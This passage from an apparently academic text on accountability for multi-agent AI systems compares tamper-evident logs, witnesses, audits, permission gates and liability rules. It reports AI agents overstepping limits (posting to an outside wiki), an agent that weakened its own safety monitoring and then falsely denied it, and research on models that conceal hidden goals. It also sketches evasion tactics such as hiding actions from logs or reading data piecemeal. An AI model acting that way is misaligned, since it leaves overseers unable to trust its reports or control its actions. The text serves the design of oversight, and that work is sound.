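The JustAct prototype has two layers. Agents exchange statements and take actions in the *control plane*, and read and write datasets in the *data plane*. In the 2026 revision, Esterhuyse and colleagues connect the two layers through the data store, which lets an agent read or write a dataset only if the agent cites an action with that effect, whether or not the action is permitted.

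If Dan wants the patient list, he cannot cite Amy's action, because its effect is that Amy reads the patient count. He has to take his own action, with a payload that makes "Dan reads the patient list" true. The store releases the list even though the payload fails the permission test. But the log now contains Dan's name, his payload and the read, so any auditor who runs the test will find the violation.

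The link therefore prevents access that leaves no trace, but it does not prevent violations. Its advantage over a full permission gate is that it does not block a doctor who urgently needs a record and has no time to find a valid payload. The doctor would still have broken the rules, and the others could decide afterwards how to respond.

This guarantee depends on the prototype's central log. In the code, an actor chooses who receives news of its action, just as it chooses who receives a statement. Amy's script sends the news to everyone, but Dan could send it to only one accomplice. Organisations that run separate systems therefore need another way to make sure actions become known.

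### Logs that reveal tampering

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe how each organisation can keep its own log in a way that lets others detect changes. The method relies on a *hash function*, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Every log entry has a hash that depends on the hash of the entry before it:

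$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\|\, s_k \,\|\, t_k \,\|\, H(c_k))$$

Here *H* is the hash function, *s<sub>k</sub>* is the entry's sequence number, *t<sub>k</sub>* its type, and *c<sub>k</sub>* its content. The double bars join the pieces. If SURF changes entry 15, the hashes of that entry and every later one change.

The chain alone proves nothing, because SURF could rewrite the whole log and recompute all the hashes. Other agents must therefore hold signed copies of some of them. When SURF sends the filtered list to St. Antonius, the exchange works as follows:

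1. SURF logs the message and computes the new hash.
2. It sends the message with the previous hash, the sequence number, and its signature on the sequence number and the new hash.
3. St. Antonius recomputes the hash, checks the signature and keeps the signed hash. If the signature is invalid, it discards the message.
4. St. Antonius logs the receipt and returns an acknowledgement, which contains a signed hash from its own log.
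5. Both pass the signed hashes they have received to other agents, which compare them with the logs.

After the third step, SURF is committed to everything it had logged by then. If it later presents a log that does not lead to the hash it signed, the hospital can prove the tampering to anyone.

The comparison in the last step catches agents that keep two logs. Suppose a server has 10 units of storage to lend. It promises 8 units to one client and 5 to another, and records each promise in a separate log. Each client sees a log with no faults. But when somebody compares the clients' signed hashes, the server cannot produce a single chain that contains both.

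### Witnesses and their verdicts

PeerReview assigns every computer in the network, or *node*, a set of other nodes as *witnesses*. A witness regularly collects the node's signed hashes, requests the log entries since its last check, and confirms that they form one chain. It then starts its own copy of the node's official software from a saved state, feeds it the inputs in the log, and compares the outputs with those in the log. A difference proves that the node did not follow the protocol. The witness can pass this evidence to other nodes, which can check it without trusting the witness.

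A node can be judged *exposed* or *suspected*. It is exposed if somebody has proof against it, such as a wrong output or a log that contradicts its own signature. It is suspected if it fails to acknowledge a message or to answer a request for its log. Silence does not prove a fault, because a slow network can also cause it. A suspected node is cleared once it responds, and other nodes can refuse to deal with it until then.

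Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees, provided that messages eventually arrive and that each node, or at least one of its witnesses, is honest. First, whenever a fault affects an honest node, the honest nodes eventually expose or permanently suspect a faulty node involved in it, though this may be an accomplice that passed on the fault's consequences rather than the node that started it. Second, honest nodes never expose another honest node or suspect it forever. The guarantees set no deadline for detection, so the system suits faults that others can repair. Haeberlen and colleagues warn that accountability alone is not enough when a fault could delete every copy of a file or make a cash machine pay out.

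They tested the system on a video network in which 100 viewers had to forward part of the stream to each other. A viewer that forwarded nothing stopped receiving the video. One that forwarded data only when its witnesses challenged it still received most of the video, but had to send more data than if it had cooperated. In a shared email system, three nodes tried to censor a stored object by denying that it existed. The witnesses exposed the nodes after their first false answer, and the system restored the object from its archive.

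### What witnesses cost

Signing and checking messages added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request on 2007 computers. This delay matters for a file server that answers thousands of small requests, but hardly matters for a language-model agent that takes seconds to decide what to do.

The witnesses' work adds more load. With two witnesses per node, a file server could handle only about a third as many requests, because it also had to replay the requests of two other servers. When requests came in short bursts and the servers postponed their audits to quieter periods, they almost regained their full speed. In the email system, five witnesses per node increased average network traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

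The number of witnesses depends on how certain the agents want to be. Suppose a share *φ* of *N* nodes may be faulty. To be sure that every node has an honest witness, each needs about *φN* witnesses, which is 100 if a tenth of 1,000 nodes may be faulty. But if the system picks *ψ* witnesses at random, the chance that all of a node's witnesses are faulty is about *φ<sup>ψ</sup>*. To keep the chance of this happening anywhere in the network below *P*, the nodes need

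$$(1 - \varphi^{\psi})^N \geq 1 - P \iff \psi \geq \frac{\ln\left(1 - (1 - P)^{1/N}\right)}{\ln \varphi}$$

For 1,000 nodes and a *P* of 1%, five witnesses are enough. Accepting a very small risk saves most of the work. The calculation assumes that faulty nodes cannot choose whom they watch or create extra identities to increase their share. PeerReview prevents nodes from creating extra identities by requiring each node to have a key tied to a single identity.

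Witnesses also need a reason to do the work, because a witness that skips its checks saves effort, much like an auditor that stops auditing once every agent complies. PeerReview does not solve the problem of selfish nodes. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) presents a later protocol designed for networks of such nodes.

### Adapting the method to AI agents

PeerReview's replay works only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Agents built on language models often don't meet this condition, because the models usually generate text partly at random. Replaying every decision would also take about as much computation as making it.

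JustAct offers a way to avoid this problem. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that auditors could check a log directly against a formal specification where one exists, and JustAct's permission test is such a specification. A witness would confirm that Amy's log forms one chain and then run the test on each action, without needing to rerun her software to see whether it would make the same choice again.

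The agents could also copy how PeerReview isolates suspected nodes. An agreement could require every payload to include a witness's statement that the actor had opened its log for the previous month. The statement would have to name the month, because statements never expire, and the agents would have to update the agreement each month to require the latest statement. An agent that refused to open its log could then take no permitted action.

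An agent that writes its own log can leave things out. InterSAGE, proposed by Zou and colleagues, would have the kernel, the protected core of the operating system, record every action in a hash chain and sign it with a key the agent cannot reach. Their earlier design, BlockA2A, relied on a blockchain, but delays, fees and the need for all participants to share a ledger limited where it could run. Using the kernel avoids those problems and protects the log from the agent. It gives less protection against a dishonest operator, who normally controls the machine and its kernel, so partners would still need signed copies of the hashes.

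### Actions that never reach the log

A tamper-evident log shows whether somebody has changed an entry, but not whether an agent recorded everything it did. PeerReview partly solves this problem, because an honest recipient of a message keeps its own signed record of the exchange. But if SURF sends the patient list to Dan over a private channel and both leave it out of their logs, no witness will notice.

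Haeberlen and colleagues argue that such cases have little practical importance, because a fault that no honest node can observe makes no difference to the honest nodes. This is reasonable for a file server, where a fault matters only if somebody receives a wrong answer. It does not hold for confidential data, because disclosing the list harms the patients whether or not any honest agent can observe it.

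Some actions bypass the logged system. If Dan had read data through a hole in the data store, as the administrator suspected, the read would have cited no action and the control plane would contain no sign of it.

The best remedy is often a record kept by whoever owns the resource. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The day after they published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The evidence came from the wiki's log, so it did not depend on what the agents or OpenAI chose to report.

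St. Antonius can protect itself in the same way by logging every access to its patient list, including access to backups, and comparing this log with the actions agents have declared. A read without a matching declared action would show that somebody had bypassed the system.

### Evidence that disappears

No organisation can keep its logs forever, so PeerReview lets nodes delete entries after a fixed time, which Haeberlen and colleagues recommend setting to months. Exposed nodes stay exposed, because others can verify the evidence against them without the old entries. But a suspected node that refuses to answer can wait until the entries expire and then be trusted again. It gains little if the other nodes avoid it for those months, and an operator can permanently exclude nodes that stay silent for too long.

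An agent that destroys its log early can't prove that it followed the rules, though the other agents may be unable to prove that it broke them. PeerReview would only treat the agent as suspected. JustAct's first duty is stricter because it requires the actor to have proof ready at all times. The agents could agree to treat missing proof as a violation, but they might then punish an honest agent whose disk failed. If witnesses keep copies of the log, that risk is small and an agent gains nothing by deleting the original.

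### Private data in the log

PeerReview allows any node to inspect another's log, so Haeberlen and colleagues advise keeping cryptographic keys and unencrypted private information out of the part that witnesses check. This worked in their email system because the messages were encrypted and witnesses only had to check how nodes stored and delivered them. In JustAct, the private information may be what permits an action, as with the consent statement that names Billy, Wally and Berty.

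SURF could keep the payloads private by publishing only their hashes. The formula for the chain uses the hash of each entry's content, so Bob could check that SURF's log was intact without reading the payloads. SURF would show the full payloads only to an auditor whom the hospital trusts, and could not substitute a different payload because its hash would not match the published one. Bob might still guess the patients' names and test his guesses against the hashes, so SURF would have to add a secret random number to each payload before hashing it. Bob would have to trust the auditor's verdict unless SURF supplied a zero-knowledge proof.

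The coarser consent statement described earlier hides the details even from trusted auditors. Esterhuyse and colleagues suggest that the statement's author keep a private log of the full reasoning and of how it produced the shorter version. An auditor with this log could recover what the public statement left out.

### Why an agent's own account is not enough

Asking an agent what it did would take much less work than checking its actions, but its answer may be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

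Training can make such accounts more honest. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a confession that states how well it complied with its instructions. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission does not lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that it failed to confess must be higher. For example, if it had broken its instructions in one case out of five, it would have failed to confess about 22% of its violations.

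Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit factual mistakes in simple question-and-answer exchanges. They then gave the models a longer task with a hidden harmful goal and told them to conceal it. Questioning the trained models revealed the hidden goals with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. Models without this training lied and scored 0. The trained models also revealed between 28% and 100% of the goals' details. But the researchers had put these goals in the instructions, so the result is weaker evidence that a model would admit to a goal it had picked up in training.

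Confessions, like reports from peers, show auditors where to look. If agents committed 50 violations and confessed to 39, auditors could find those 39 without sampling. They would still need a complete log to find the other 11.

In actual use, a confession may also lead to a penalty, which gives the operator a reason to run an agent that keeps quiet. A lower penalty *F<sub>c</sub>* for confessed violations could help, if it is at least as large as the gain and no larger than the expected penalty for silence:

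$$g \leq F_c \leq a \times d \times F$$

If an agent gains 50 from a violation, the full penalty is 1,000 and auditors check 10% of actions, the penalty for a confessed violation should be between 50 and 90. If auditors checked only 5% of actions, no penalty would meet both conditions. Honest confessions therefore depend on audits and can't replace them.

### Record-keeping duties in law

European law contains partial counterparts to both duties. Esterhuyse and colleagues point out that when the processing of personal data is based on consent, the General Data Protection Regulation requires the data controller to be able to show that the person consented. This resembles the duty to be ready with proof, though it covers only one of the conditions a JustAct payload might have to meet.

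Article 12 of the EU AI Act is closer to a duty not to hide actions. It requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system's release. Under other articles, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can request them from providers.

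A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only counts patients would probably not be high-risk, so the duties might never apply to it.

Article 12 also requires less than JustAct does. It does not require hash chains or signed copies, and it gives SURF no right to see the hospital's logs. Agents from different organisations would have to agree on such access in their contracts.

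An event can also be recorded without being disclosed to anyone. Writing about the wiki episode, Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, although the AI Act's rules on reporting serious safety issues might. OpenAI has announced a voluntary framework for disclosing them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that expanding existing transparency laws would be more durable, because the laws would then cover incidents at every company.

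## Which strategy costs least, and how they combine

Checking an action beforehand takes work every time, even when the action is permitted, while trust takes none until something goes wrong. Which strategy costs less depends on how much harm a violation would do, which agent does the work, and what information that agent has.

| Strategy | Who does the work | When it stops or finds a violation | Information needed | Effect on permitted actions | Typical failure |
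|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | The actor | Before the action | A payload and the current agreements | The actor may give up before finding a payload | The actor skips the check or misreads a rule |
| Permission gate | The owner of the resource | Before the action | Every fact the rules depend on | It wrongly refuses some | An agent goes around it, or a fact is missing |
| Proof from the actor | The actor builds the proof, the receiver tests it | After the action, before the receiver relies on it | The payload and the agreements in force at the time | They wait for the proof | Two agents wait for each other, or the proof reveals secrets |
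| Trust with random audits | The auditor, for a sample of actions | After the action, if at all | A complete log and the agreements in force at the time | They go ahead at once | The harm is permanent, or the penalty is too small |
| Trust with reports from peers | Peers and the auditor | After the action, if a peer noticed it | Whatever peers happened to see | They go ahead, but honest agents may face false reports | Peers lie or stay silent |

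### A worked cost comparison

Suppose St. Antonius can either check each of SURF's actions before relying on it, or trust SURF and leave violations to an auditor. Checking everything costs, per action,

$$c + q(1-d)L + (1-q)rv$$

The three terms are the check itself, the harm from violations it misses, and the value lost when it refuses permitted actions. Trust with audits costs

$$am + q'L$$

where *q′* is the share of actions that are violations when agents know about the audits.

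For illustration, suppose a check costs 2, catches 95% of violations and wrongly refuses 2% of permitted actions, with each wrongful refusal losing 20. Without audits, 1% of actions break the rules. Auditing 6% of actions reduces violations to 0.4% of actions. Each audit costs 20 because the auditor has to collect old evidence. The remaining violations may be mistakes, which the penalty doesn't deter as it does deliberate violations.

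| Cost per action | Harm of 100 | Harm of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every action | 2.45 | 2.65 |
| Trust with audits | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| Trust without audits, if violations stay at 1% | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Checking becomes cheaper than auditing when the harm exceeds

$$\frac{c + (1-q)rv - am}{q' - q(1-d)} = \frac{1.196}{0.0035} \approx 342$$

Trust without audits costs least when the harm is below 200, but only if SURF behaves just as well when it isn't audited. If its violation rate rose to 3%, audits would be worth their cost above a harm of about 46.

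The break-even point of 342 is sensitive to some inputs and hardly affected by others:

| Change to one input | Harm above which checking is cheaper than auditing |
|---|---|
| A check costs 1 instead of 2 | 56 |
| A check costs 4 | 913 |
| An audit costs 10 instead of 20 | 513 |
| An audit costs 40 | Checking is always cheaper |
| Violations under audit are 0.2% instead of 0.4% | 797 |
| Violations under audit are 0.8% | 159 |
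| The check refuses 5% of permitted actions instead of 2% | 511 |
| The check catches 85% of violations instead of 95% | 478 |
| Violations without audits are 2% instead of 1% | 397 |

The costs of a check and an audit and the violation rate under audit matter most. St. Antonius can measure both costs by tracking the time checks and audits take, but the violation rate is much harder to know. Suppose the auditor examines 600 of 10,000 actions and finds two violations. Since audits miss one violation in ten, the best estimate of the rate is 0.37%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04% to 1.3%. Auditing costs less at the lower end of that range whatever the harm, but at the upper end checking costs less if the harm is above about 90. The auditor would need far more data to choose between them, and missing log entries would bias the estimate however much data there was.

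The harm is also hard to quantify. A hospital can work out what it costs to restore a deleted dataset, but it has no obvious way to put a monetary value on the harm of Dan learning that Billy is a patient.

None of the experiments discussed so far tested self-checks, demands for proof, trust and audits on the same tasks, so the ranking here is based on arithmetic. Shang and colleagues compared self-regulation with separate guards, and Ng and Shen compared a court with private punishment and with a mediator.

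### Four factors from the economics of accidents

The cost model adds up everyone's costs, but different agents pay them. If SURF pays for the safeguard and St. Antonius suffers the harm, SURF has little reason to buy it, even if it would save the two of them money overall.

Economists have long studied this problem for accidents. Safety regulation sets requirements before anything happens, as a permission gate does. Liability makes people pay for harm afterwards, and the threat of paying encourages them to take care, much as an audit with a penalty does. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four factors that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible can pay, whether that person can escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

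Different parties know different things about AI agents. Amy knows which statements support an action and includes that information in the payload, so a gate that receives it needs little information of its own. The hospital probably knows more than SURF about how sensitive its data are, which favours letting the hospital set the checks. A gate without access to the relevant facts, like the one in Im's study, resembles a badly informed regulator. An auditor who can collect the missing facts later would make better decisions.

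The second factor, ability to pay, is a serious problem for small operators. Shavell (2005) analyses "judgment-proof" people, whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. Suppose an operator has 10,000 and its agent could cause 1,000,000 in harm. A safeguard that lowers the chance of this harm by one percentage point is worth 10,000 to society but only 100 to the operator, because the operator can lose at most 10,000. Shavell considers two remedies, a minimum level of assets and compulsory liability insurance. Insurance might suit AI agents well, because an insurer that has to pay for violations has its own reason to ask whether an agent runs behind a gate.

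The more violations escape detection, the larger the penalty has to be, and the fewer operators can afford it. An auditor who examines 6% of actions and detects 90% of the violations among them catches 5.4% of all violations. For the operator's expected penalty to equal a harm of 500, the penalty would have to be about 9,260. JustAct helps a little because every payload names the actor, so nobody can dispute who took a prohibited action once an auditor has found it.

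Liability usually costs less to run. Shavell points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that a regulator assesses compliance whether or not harm occurs, while a court examines conduct only after harm. Courts therefore examine fewer cases and can examine each more closely. Random audits do not have this advantage. If every violation caused visible harm, the auditor could wait for it and examine 4 actions in 1,000 instead of 60. Even at 100 per audit, this would cost 0.40 per action instead of 1.20. But reading patient data without permission may cause no visible harm.

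For software, checking actions beforehand may be cheaper. The NOMOS gate checks an action in microseconds, while a person may need an hour to reconstruct what happened. If running a check cost nothing, the only costs in the example would be wrongful refusals, at about 0.40 per action, and the few violations that the check missed. Checking every action would then cost less than auditing 6% of them, however much harm a violation caused.

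Shavell concludes that societies broadly choose well between the two systems, leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health or the environment. By the same reasoning, St. Antonius could have auditors review the use of a harmless counting program afterwards, but require a check before any access to its patient list.

### Why prior rules and later penalties can work together

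The two systems can also offset each other's weaknesses. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that using both is generally better than using either alone. A regulator with imperfect information sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for firms that could do little harm and too lax for those that could do a lot. Liability gives the more dangerous firms a reason to do more than the standard requires. The standard sets a minimum for firms that expect to escape a lawsuit or could not pay damages.

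Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give a different reason, which applies even if every offender can pay and none escapes. A firm often does not know how much care a court will later demand. If it takes care *x*, its expected cost is

$$C(x) + R(x)A(x)$$

where *C* is the cost of the care, *A* is the expected loss from accidents, and *R* is the chance that the court will demand more care than the firm took. If the court does, the firm pays for the whole loss. Otherwise it pays nothing.

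This uncertainty has two opposite effects. The firm may get away without paying, so it counts only part of the harm that extra care would prevent, and takes too little care. But extra care also makes it less likely that the court will find the firm liable, which can lead it to take too much. If *x\** is the best level of care for society, the firm takes too little when

$$C'(x^*)\,(1 - R(x^*)) > f(x^*)\,A(x^*)$$

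Here *C′* is the cost of one more unit of care, and *f* is the probability density of the court's standard, which measures how likely the standard is to lie close to *x\**. When the firm is very unsure of the standard, *f* is small and the firm takes too little care. When the firm is nearly sure, *f* is large and it takes too much care, to be safe.

In this model, a minimum standard always increases care, so it helps if firms would otherwise take too little and does harm if they would otherwise take too much. Where it helps, the regulator should set it below the best level of care, because the threat of liability raises care the rest of the way. The published version by Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) keeps the conclusion that regulation can correct the faults of liability under uncertainty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later noted that the argument needs one further, mild assumption.

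JustAct removes most of this uncertainty, because an actor can run the same test that an auditor would run later. Kolstad and colleagues' argument therefore gives little reason to add gates to JustAct. Shavell's argument is still a good reason to add them, since some operators will be unable to pay or hard to catch.

Their argument matters more for rules that require judgement, such as a ban on misleading advertisements. It is a reason to use a gate that blocks only clear violations and let auditors decide the rest. The guard that Shang and colleagues trained could work this way by sending an auditor the calls that it rates as suspicious but does not block. This would save work only if few harmless calls were rated suspicious. Passing the gate must not count as a defence in a later audit. Kolstad and colleagues observe that courts likewise do not treat compliance with an agency's standard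 as a complete defence to a negligence claim.

### Matching the strategy to the action

The simplest useful mixture checks actions that nobody can undo and audits the others. Suppose 10% of actions are irreversible and would cause a harm of 2,000 if prohibited, while the rest would cause a harm of 100. With the same costs as before, the averages are:

| Strategy | Average cost per action |
|---|---|
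| Check everything | 2.54 |
| Audit everything at 6% | 2.36 |
| Check irreversible actions, audit the rest | 1.78 |

The mixture tolerates some mistakes in sorting the actions. If the agents wrongly treated half of the irreversible actions as harmless, the average cost would rise only to 2.07. Deliberate evasion is a bigger danger. Dan could copy a patient list one record at a time, so that each read seemed too small to check. To catch this, the gate would have to count what each agent had read in total.

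The choice of strategy also depends on how often the rules change. Esterhuyse and colleagues contrast two kinds of system. One has fixed permissions and systematically prevents violations, which makes it predictable and efficient. The other changes permissions often and enforces them loosely, which gives agents more flexibility. An organisation could build its most stable rules into a gate and leave the ones that change every week to auditors, who can apply a new rule without waiting for someone to update the gate.

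Random checks of trusted peers also help. Suppose St. Antonius checks 6% of SURF's actions before relying on them and reports any violation, so that SURF pays the usual penalty of 1,000. SURF then faces an average penalty of 57 per violation, which deters a violation with a gain of 50, as the audits do. If violations again fall to 0.4%, random checks cost 0.52 per action at a harm of 100 and 2.03 at a harm of 500, less than either checking or auditing in the first comparison. They are cheaper than random audits because each check costs a tenth as much and can also prevent the harm.

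They cannot replace audits, however, because the hospital can check only the actions that SURF shows it.

### The emergency stop

The emergency stop in JustAct's case study suspends every permission at once. In the 2026 revision, the administrator does this by replacing the list of agreements with an empty one, so

$$agreements(c) = [\,] \Rightarrow \forall a : \neg permitted(c, a)$$

The 2025 version achieves the same result by moving the system to a new time for which the agents have adopted no agreement.

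A suspension stops only agents that check themselves. Dan can still act after being suspended, but any action Dan takes is a violation, whatever its payload. An auditor can prove the violation without running the Slick interpreter, by showing that Dan acted after the suspension.

Suspending all actions makes violations much easier to find. Normally, an auditor might have to find 10 violations among 1,000 actions. During a suspension, the 990 permitted actions stop, so every new action in the log is a violation. A few may come from honest agents that have not yet heard about the suspension, so the auditor should find out what each agent knew before punishing it.

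The stop also protects against harm from well-behaved agents. If the agreement contains a mistake, honest agents may do harm without breaking any rule, and they are the ones that will obey the stop.

If SURF read the patient list last week, the prototype's gap between action and access would apparently let it cite the same action to read the list again during the emergency. SURF would still count as well-behaved because it would be taking no new action. A data store that looked up the current agreements at every read would prevent this, and would also stop Dan from getting data through it.

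A full stop is expensive because it halts permitted work as well. If it prevents 300 permitted actions worth 20 each, it costs 6,000, and in the case study the alarm turned out to be false. When the administrator knows roughly where the problem is, a narrower stop would do less damage. The agents could replace the agreement with a copy that contains one more rule, in simplified form:

```
error if Agent reads patients.
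```

Work on other data could then continue until the agents restored the old agreement.

Someone also has to control the power to stop work. For their experiments, Esterhuyse and colleagues had a single agent, called `consortium`, make all changes to the agreements in the 2025 prototype. In a real system, whoever controlled such an agent could halt every honest participant at will, and if the agent failed during an emergency, nobody could restart the work. The organisations could instead let any one of them suspend the agreements for a few hours and require a majority for a longer suspension.

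### When everyone assumes that someone else has checked

Esterhuyse and colleagues describe periodic audits and peer reports as redundancy that adds safety. But adding agents that could check an action may make it less likely that any of them checks it.

Suppose *n* agents are about to rely on the same dataset from SURF. Each would suffer a harm of 500 if SURF's action was prohibited, and one agent that finds a violation can warn all the others. A check still costs 2 and prevents an average harm of 4.75, so a single agent would always check. With several agents, each would prefer to let another one pay. If they cannot see whether anyone else has checked, they have the same reason to check as not to when each does so with a probability *p* that satisfies

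$$(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{c}{q \times d \times L}$$

The left side is the chance that none of the others checks.

| Agents relying on the data | Chance that each agent checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 58% | 18% |
| 5 | 19% | 34% |
| 10 | 9% | 38% |

With ten agents, a violation would do ten times as much total harm as with one, yet more than a third of the time nobody would check for it. Real agents may be more careful than this calculation assumes, or less careful if they wrongly believe that checking is someone else's job.

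The agents can avoid the problem by making one of them responsible for checking the data. That agent would sign its verdict, and the others would refuse to use the data without the signed verdict. JustAct agents could write this requirement into an agreement, so that any payload without the verdict would fail the permission test. The others should still repeat a few of the checks at random, because the responsible agent would also save effort by signing without checking.

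Several checks can also fail together. If two checks each miss 5% of violations and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of violations get past both. If they miss the same violations, 5% still get through. In JustAct, a faulty rule gets past every observer in this way. Two copies of one language model probably also share many weaknesses. A second check is more valuable if it uses different information, for instance if the hospital asks a few patients whether they consented.

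Finally, a gate may make the agents behind it careless. If a gate catches 95% of violations, an agent would have to attempt 20 times as many for the same number to get through as without it. This wide margin applies only to rules that the gate enforces. In the NOMOS retail test, the gate had no rule for two of the policy's clauses, and an agent that relied on the gate to catch its mistakes would break those clauses more often.
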